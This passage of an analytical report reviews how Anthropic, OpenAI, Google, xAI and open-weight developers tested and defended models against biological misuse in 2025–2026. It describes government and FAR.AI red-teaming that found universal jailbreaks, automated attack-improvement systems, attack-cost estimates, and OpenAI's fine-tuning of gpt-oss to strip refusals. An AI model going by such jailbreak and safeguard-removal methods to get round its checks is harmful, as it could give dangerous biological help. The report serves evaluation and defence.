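OpenAI then tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. These are high enough to be evidence against a large effect, though only barely on the first quiz, because the opposite test, for an effect *smaller* than 0.6, would have given about 0.05 and 0.01. A non-significant result alone would have meant little, because a small study can easily fail to confirm a large effect that exists.

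The quiz results are much weaker evidence against a moderate effect than against a large one. The best estimate of *d* on the first quiz is about 0.26, with a range from roughly −0.2 to 0.7. If the agent's true effect were 0.3, or about 7 points, a study of this size would probably have missed it. When OpenAI reported the quiz, it claimed only that there was no large effect. But later in the same system card, it cited the quiz as having "demonstrated" a low risk that people could piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless answers.

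The participants in OpenAI's quiz used the product with its safeguards on, so the quiz measured the model and the safeguards together. The flat result could mean that the safeguards held back useful help, that the model added little to what a search engine offers on these questions, or that an hour was too short to benefit from it. The quiz couldn't separate these explanations because no group used the model without safeguards. Anthropic's trial with 24 people could, because it included such a group, which did much better than the others.

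The study also did not test the danger that worried OpenAI most. OpenAI built its threat model around a respiratory virus, which could start a pandemic, but the quizzes covered a toxin and a bacterium, neither of which spreads readily from person to person. Good safeguards on those two subjects would still be reassuring about the classifiers in general.

### Government tests of Claude's safeguards

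Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of its classifiers before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It also gave them models without safeguards, design documents, and live access to the scores the classifiers use to decide what to block. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found a range of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, both before and after deployment.

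One universal jailbreak exposed such a basic problem that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that one attack. The redesign may have been the switch to a single safeguard that checks the question and answer together, which Anthropic's researchers described the following January, but Anthropic did not connect the two. The testers also built a system that improves attacks automatically. Shortly before Anthropic published its account in September, that system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using the result to strengthen its defenses when it published the account.

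These findings weaken the most optimistic reading of Anthropic's launch evidence. The company had reported that intensive testing found only a very small number of highly effective universal jailbreaks, but government experts with inside knowledge then found more. However, Anthropic had never said that its safeguards were unbreakable. Its policy requires only that attackers with realistic access be highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and testers who can see the classifier scores have much better access than those attackers would.

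OpenAI gave some totals, such as seven universal attacks and more than a dozen reports, while Anthropic described kinds of weakness without saying how many there were, how long each took to find or how long each stayed open. Anthropic said it had patched one group of weaknesses and that other findings had led to improvements.

### What outsiders could not check

Results like these are hard to interpret because companies fix the weaknesses that testers find, so the public learns only that the known weaknesses are gone. If AISI found seven universal attacks and OpenAI closed them all, the public still would not know whether an expert would need an afternoon or several months to find an eighth.

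OpenAI's strongest defense of its safeguards is AISI's judgment that attacks had become much harder to find by the end of testing. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns how the difficulty of finding attacks changed, rather than how many were found. It would be more useful with numbers, such as how many hours each successive attack took to find. Anthropic's researchers later published such figures for their own classifiers.

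Critics of the system card also doubted that bans would stop anyone, since a banned user can open another account. OpenAI says it has measures against banned users who return and people who use several accounts, but it described no test of those measures. Its enforcement trial, in which staff banned every active tester, did not test what a determined person would do after being banned.

The many moderation flags that AISI set off are a better argument for the safeguards, because an attacker who kept triggering them would have to keep replacing banned accounts. But OpenAI had switched off its banning system for AISI's tests, so the tests show that an attacker would probably have been noticed, but not how much bans would have slowed the work. Most of the flags also came while AISI was developing its attacks, so someone who got a finished attack from another person would presumably set off fewer.

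OpenAI's security for the model weights was the hardest part to check, because outsiders could not tell from the company's brief account whether it met its own standard for High capability. OpenAI replies that its internal Safeguards Report contains more, and that publishing some of the details would help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from an independent auditor, who could examine the controls privately and publish only a conclusion.

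Most of the early findings also reached the public through the companies. OpenAI summarized FAR.AI's and AISI's conclusions about ChatGPT agent in its own system card. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. Nothing suggests that either company misreported the findings, but each decided what to publish about its own weaknesses.

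### How robustness has changed since

The clearest independent measurement came in December 2025, when AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier system's biological safeguards in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

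A fortyfold increase in six months is impressive, but it comes from comparing just two systems. AISI did not name them, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI made either one. Seven hours is also about one working day for someone with the right skills. Anthropic's own figures were higher, perhaps partly because its bounty hunters had less inside information than government testers usually get.

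AISI had also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It reported that the prohibited information these attacks obtained had accuracy "close to that of a similarly capable model" without safeguards. Anthropic had argued that successful jailbreaks usually make a model much less useful, but AISI's finding suggests that the best attacks avoid most of that loss. AISI cautioned that the fact that a model answers does not show that a novice could use the information.

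Safeguards improved unevenly, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Biology was among the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, Davies (2025) put the effort needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Protection also varied within a single subject, and AISI sometimes got an answer to a malicious request without a jailbreak.

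More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into it. This supports the case for the 2025 decisions, because it means the extra safeguards would not have appeared on their own as models improved.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that Anthropic's newest classifiers were the most robust they had evaluated, measured by how often testers found weaknesses and how long they took to find the first one. The next month, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

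FAR.AI made the broadest public comparison in July 2026. It broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal attack.

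*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for each of the other two models, whose developers were not involved in the 2025 decisions, cost less than $300. These results are good evidence that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards had become much stronger than usual, and unlike most earlier results, they come from identical tests on competing products.

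FAR.AI described the result as a lower bound, not as proof that the safeguards are sound. It withheld some attacks, and its estimates assume a low-effort attacker. On some models, real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The $14,000 figure is also a minimum, and spending that much would not necessarily defeat the safeguards. But that sum would not be a great obstacle to the attackers in Anthropic's original threshold, who have funding and up to a year.

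Soon afterward, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported the change in August, nine days after FAR.AI published its comparison, so FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 may not apply to the looser version. If the removed blocks had mostly stopped harmless questions, the model could be as hard to misuse as before and far more useful to biologists.

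In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI described the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long conversations. OpenAI also trained the model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This partly addresses the worry about persistent attackers, at least while they keep the same account.

Outside tests of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed that robustness can also decline. SecureBio received early access on 26 October and evaluated the model with the biological classifiers switched off, to measure its own safeguards. On one test of clearly dangerous requests, it refused 2.1%. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request under the same conditions. SecureBio reported the problem within four days, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused all the requests before releasing the model on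 17 November.

Users of the finished product would probably not have noticed the lapse. With all the safeguards on, every version that SecureBio tried refused every request in the test, because the classifiers blocked what the model itself did not, as layered safeguards are meant to do. But for a while the classifiers provided almost all the protection on that test, and they are the layer that an attacker would try to get past and that OpenAI may switch off for trusted customers.

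The episode is also a better example of outside review than anything published in 2025. SecureBio chose its own methods, published the results under its own name, and described both the failure and the repair. The full technical report is public, so readers no longer have to rely on a few sentences in the developer's system card.

Such access remains voluntary, however. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, although it gave access to similar American organizations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The model has looser safeguards and is open only to approved partners, so preventing misuse depends more on vetting customers than on blocking answers. The British government said that AISI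 "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### Whether anyone has checked "one day in five to ten"

In May 2025, Anthropic's central estimate was that highly effective jailbreaks would be publicly available on 10–20% of days or fewer. No one appears to have publicly checked that estimate. Tests since then have mostly measured how hard jailbreaks are to find, but the estimate also depends on how many people publish them and how long each one keeps working.

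The estimate covers only jailbreaks that anyone could find with an ordinary internet search. AISI broke every system it tried, but it reports what it finds to the developer, so its success doesn't refute the estimate. FAR.AI's failure to break Claude Fable 5 doesn't confirm the estimate either, because FAR.AI tested one model over a limited period and someone else may have published an attack that it did not try.

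A proper check would need a record of when each public universal jailbreak appeared, when it stopped working and how much it impaired the model. Anthropic is well placed to keep this record through its bug bounty and threat intelligence work, and it promised to monitor how often such jailbreaks were publicly available. Publishing only the number of days they were available would reveal little about the attacks.

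Evidence on repair times is just as thin. Anthropic expected to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days, but the jailbreak that forced a redesign must have been harder to fix. The best-documented public example comes from cybersecurity. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had addressed the problem, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Those 18 days include the government's deliberations, so the technical repair may have been much quicker.

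The estimate also leaves out some ways the safeguards could fail. Anthropic wrote that if its output classifiers went down and the model kept answering harmful questions, it would treat this as similar to a public jailbreak but worse, though it expected such failures to be rare. If public jailbreaks were far more common than it expected, it might add stronger classifiers or raise its bounties, but it described these responses as examples rather than commitments.

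## What other developers did with models of similar capability

An attacker refused by Claude or ChatGPT can try another company's model, so a safeguard on one model reduces the total danger only to the extent that attackers can't get equal help elsewhere. If nine in ten blocked attackers would switch to an equally useful unguarded model, even a perfect safeguard would remove only a tenth of the danger the guarded model had posed. Google DeepMind accepts in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that some of its protections would make society safer "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

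### Who had reported biological tests by June 2025

Three weeks after Claude Opus 4 came out, Ho and Berg compared what eight developers had published about biological testing of their latest models:

| Developer | Biological testing reported by 13 June 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI | Four evaluations of o3 and o4-mini |
| Google DeepMind | Five evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly multiple-choice |
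| Meta | Tests of Llama 4 that included red-teaming, with no further details |
| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | None |

Only Anthropic gave clear thresholds for particular tests, and only Anthropic reported a trial in which people used its current models. Meta had run a written trial for Llama 3, an older model.

A developer that publishes nothing may still have run tests. xAI, for example, wrote in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four biological tests, but didn't say whether it had used them. But as Ho and Berg point out, developers have a reason to test less thoroughly or report less, because a worrying result means more safety work.

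The gaps were also worrying because the public knew least about the models whose safeguards users could remove. Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had all released the weights of major models.

### Google's early warning

Google's counterpart to CBRN-3 and High is CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it if it can substantially increase the ability of a "low-resourced actor" to cause mass casualties. Google also sets an alert threshold well below this level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google considers it unlikely that any of its models will reach Level 1 before the next regular tests.

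Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 without a safety report. It told reporters on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but a week later Fortune (2025) reported that nothing had appeared. The company's eventual technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), found that the model's answers were detailed enough to lower some barriers for an attacker, but that it did not consistently help with the steps that usually stop people. The model reached an alert threshold only for cybersecurity. For biology, Google expected no model to reach Uplift Level 1 before the next regular tests.

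That forecast covered versions of the model up to 17 June. On 1 August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google could not rule out that this model had reached Uplift Level 1, so the safety margin had lasted about six weeks. Google noticed in time because it also runs its full tests whenever a model seems exceptionally better than the last.

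Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) shows how much the decision rested on expert opinion. On open-ended questions, Google again found that the model did not consistently get people through every key step, the same finding that had led it to clear Gemini 2.5 Pro. This time it also asked eight internal and seven external experts to test the model on attack scenarios. They estimated that it would help substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Google gave this exercise and the model's general ability as its main reasons for declaring the alert. Specialists later overestimated how well novices would do in the Active Site trial, so the experts' estimates for Deep Think may also have been too high.

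Google called its response precautionary, as Anthropic and OpenAI had. It launched Deep Think with measures to block dangerous answers and automated monitoring followed by human review, and it could disable accounts. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed an internal safety case before the launch. To protect the model weights, Google relied on the second of RAND's five security levels, which is less demanding than Anthropic's aim of stopping organized criminals and most insiders.

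Google published no figures on how often its safeguards worked. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an outside comparison of four developers, found that Google had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, while OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that theirs were robust. Outsiders can therefore confirm that Google acted at release, but not that its safeguards were as strong as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

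Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in September that it applies mitigations before a model reaches a critical level, and it did so with later models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google placed both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below Uplift Level 1 but deployed precautionary mitigations for each. Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold.

Google's formal finding looks lenient next to OpenAI's. In SecureBio's April 2026 testing, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and outperformed every human expert who had taken it. The only earlier model to do that was Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High, but Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own, broadly similar level. The companies' labels are therefore a poor guide to which model is more dangerous.

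### xAI and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4, a reasoning model, on 9 July 2025. Eight days later, on the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that the company had published no safety results. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no details. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

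xAI published its results on 20 August, 42 days after the release. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) names expert-level biology as the area of highest concern:

| Test | Grok 4, developer version | Grok 4, consumer version | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCT, text-only questions | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-Bench | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
| WMDP, biology questions | 87% | 88% | Not given |

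xAI left out the VCT questions that include images, so these scores aren't directly comparable with o3's 43.8% on the full test. They still put Grok 4 far above the expert baseline that had already caused concern about o3.

xAI said that because of these results it had deployed filters against biological and chemical weapons on all its products. The filters were meant to block detailed help with the steps xAI had identified as critical to making such weapons. xAI did not say whether the filters were running on 9 July or how many dangerous requests they caught. If xAI added them later, Grok 4 was available for up to six weeks with less protection than its developer thought it needed.

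xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of a large set of harmful requests, even with jailbreaks. Those requests covered many kinds of crime, so the result doesn't show how well the biological filters worked. Microsoft offers Grok 4 to its own customers, and its catalog entry, *Grok 4*, reports that the model scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests than other models Microsoft offers on the same service. The difference may come from the setup, because much of Grok 4's caution depended on written instructions that xAI placed before each conversation.

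xAI's reporting has since become more regular. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) acknowledges that advanced models without safeguards could lower the barrier to biological weapons, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of these capabilities.

### Models whose safeguards users can remove

Google and xAI run their models on their own systems, so they can add filters or ban accounts. A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone can download the weights and run the model elsewhere. The only safeguards that remain are those trained into the model, and users can remove them with further training.

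Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the test. The researchers first trained the larger model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained it further on biology and web browsing to make it as dangerous as they could.

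On OpenAI's own biological tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the others. It was much worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four SecureBio tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

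This was a much better test than counting how often the released version refuses, but its conclusion depended on o3 being below the High threshold, and OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent had put that in doubt. If o3 was already over the threshold, OpenAI had published the weights of a model that an expert could bring to roughly o3's level.

OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. On most of OpenAI's biological tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the same level. The altered gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese model, by only 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests when both could browse the web. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the Chinese models to bring out their full ability, so the true gap may have been smaller.

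That reasoning is fair for a single release but risky as a general rule. If every developer compares its model only with the best one already released, a series of small steps can carry open-weight models past a threshold without the comparison giving any developer a reason to withhold its model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

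Removing biological data from training may reduce a model's biology capability less than one might hope. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction.

Evidence on the newer Chinese models mostly covers their general ability and how readily they answer questions. The US government's AI testing center, CAISI (2026), judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had treated as High for biological risk. CAISI's tests did not measure biological risk, so the result suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two models have similar biological ability.

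CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a test of whether models answer sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, answered far more of them than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the answers were complete and detailed, but not whether they were correct. It also noted that anyone running the model on their own machines can get around its refusals.

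SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* made the broadest comparison, covering 52 models from ten developers. BioTIER is a set of 542 questions written by experts. Models should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144, which are harmless. The share of dangerous questions that models refused ranged from under 10% to nearly all, and the best open-weight model refused less than half. SecureBio argued that even the strictest closed models gave little practical security if capable and permissive open-weight models were freely available.

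### How long the protected models' lead lasted

The available comparisons put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones:

| What the comparison measured | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecureBio's biology tests | o3, April 2025 | gpt-oss, released August 2025, after OpenAI's retraining | About 4 months |
| CAISI's general tests | GPT-5, August 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
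| CAISI's general tests | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | Best closed models since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | About 4 months |

According to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is ahead. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so the four-month estimate probably understates how far open models lag behind closed ones.

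The low estimate of the time it took for a model to match Claude Opus 4 is 75 days, the gap between its release and that of gpt-oss. Opus 4 had not beaten o3 on the VCT, and gpt-oss could roughly match o3 on biology questions. The high estimate is roughly eight months, which would put the match in about January 2026, based on CAISI's finding that Chinese models usually trail American ones by that long. For ChatGPT agent, the low estimate is 19 days.

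The higher estimate may be closer for long planning tasks, the work that worried Anthropic most. Opus 4 stood out on these tasks, which depend on general ability as well as knowledge of biology. But no one appears to have published results from Anthropic's planning trial, or anything like it, for DeepSeek's models or gpt-oss, so the evidence doesn't allow an estimate much more precise than two and a half to eight months.

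The lead may have been shorter among closed models. Grok 4 came out 48 days after Opus 4, and it is unclear whether its biological filters were working at launch.

Once open-weight models pass a fixed level of danger, a developer's lead over them matters less. Anthropic and OpenAI could still be months ahead in 2026, but their safeguards would prevent only the additional harm their newer models made possible. If GPT-5 reached the High threshold, the match between GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro means that by April 2026 novices could probably get similar help without any of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached High, and if the model did not, the match is less alarming.

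Safeguards on the most popular models may still stop some attackers. A careless attacker may not look beyond a familiar chatbot, and a novice is unlikely to own data-center chips like those CAISI used to run GLM-5.2. But other companies host open-weight models online, so a determined attacker would not need their own hardware.

### Whether others followed

The best defence of the developers that adopted safeguards early is that someone had to go first. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. By 20 August, OpenAI, Google and xAI had each said that a model might have dangerous biological capabilities and described added protections. An attacker would have found fewer leading closed models without safeguards in September than in June.

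Developers also came to use many of the same tests. xAI used SecureBio's VCT for Grok 4, and Google used an earlier version for Gemini. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe SecureBio's aim of turning separate testing projects into "something closer to an ecosystem". Newer companies also use shared tests. In November 2026, Reflection reported that its Beam model refused 64.6% of BioTIER's dangerous questions, the second-highest score among the 13 models it compared, and responded as expected to 97.2% of the harmless ones.

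Anthropic's example may have made it easier for other developers to call a model potentially dangerous and still release it, but the sequence doesn't prove that its decision caused theirs. Google had published its framework in May 2024, and each company's models were reaching similar capability levels at about the same time, so some companies would probably have acted anyway.

Closed models also varied in how strict they became. Over three months in 2026, SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30% after Google added blocks on developer access, with no increase in refusals of harmless ones. In the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer dangerous questions than before. Marshall and colleagues warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which an attacker takes each question to whichever model will answer it.

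The example has had the least effect on open-weight models. Z.ai reported no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2, and live classifiers can't protect weights that someone else controls. Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers will need new methods, such as training that is hard to undo, along with better public defenses against biological threats. Commercial pressure may reduce the number of open releases. NTI reported in spring 2026 that Alibaba might be moving toward closed models to focus on profit.

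### When thresholds became legal duties

In mid-2025, a developer that ignored its own threshold risked little more than criticism. Two sets of rules have since changed that:

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million |
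| Who sets the capability threshold | The developer, subject to review by the European Commission | The developer |
| What reaching it requires | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or hold back or withdraw the model | Follow the safeguards in the developer's own published framework |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The AI Act requires these providers to test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply and lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must also define levels of risk in advance and send the Commission a report on each model.

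Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the AI Act's requirements in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover the most powerful ones, so a Chinese developer that offers such a model in Europe has the same basic duties as OpenAI.

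SB 53 mainly requires companies to follow and explain their own commitments. A large developer must publish its framework, follow it, and release a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases the model. A company above the revenue limit therefore could not lawfully publish that summary six weeks after release, as xAI did with Grok 4. It can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

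Neither law sets a common biological threshold, so two companies can still classify similar models differently. SB 53 also doesn't cover some of the most relevant developers. Z.ai had the leading open-weight model in June 2026, but CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million, far below the law's revenue cutoff.

Marshall and colleagues expect the AI Act to push developers toward more formal and standardized risk assessments. That expectation has not been properly tested in biology, since no regulator appears to have publicly penalized a developer over a biological threshold under either law by early December 2026.
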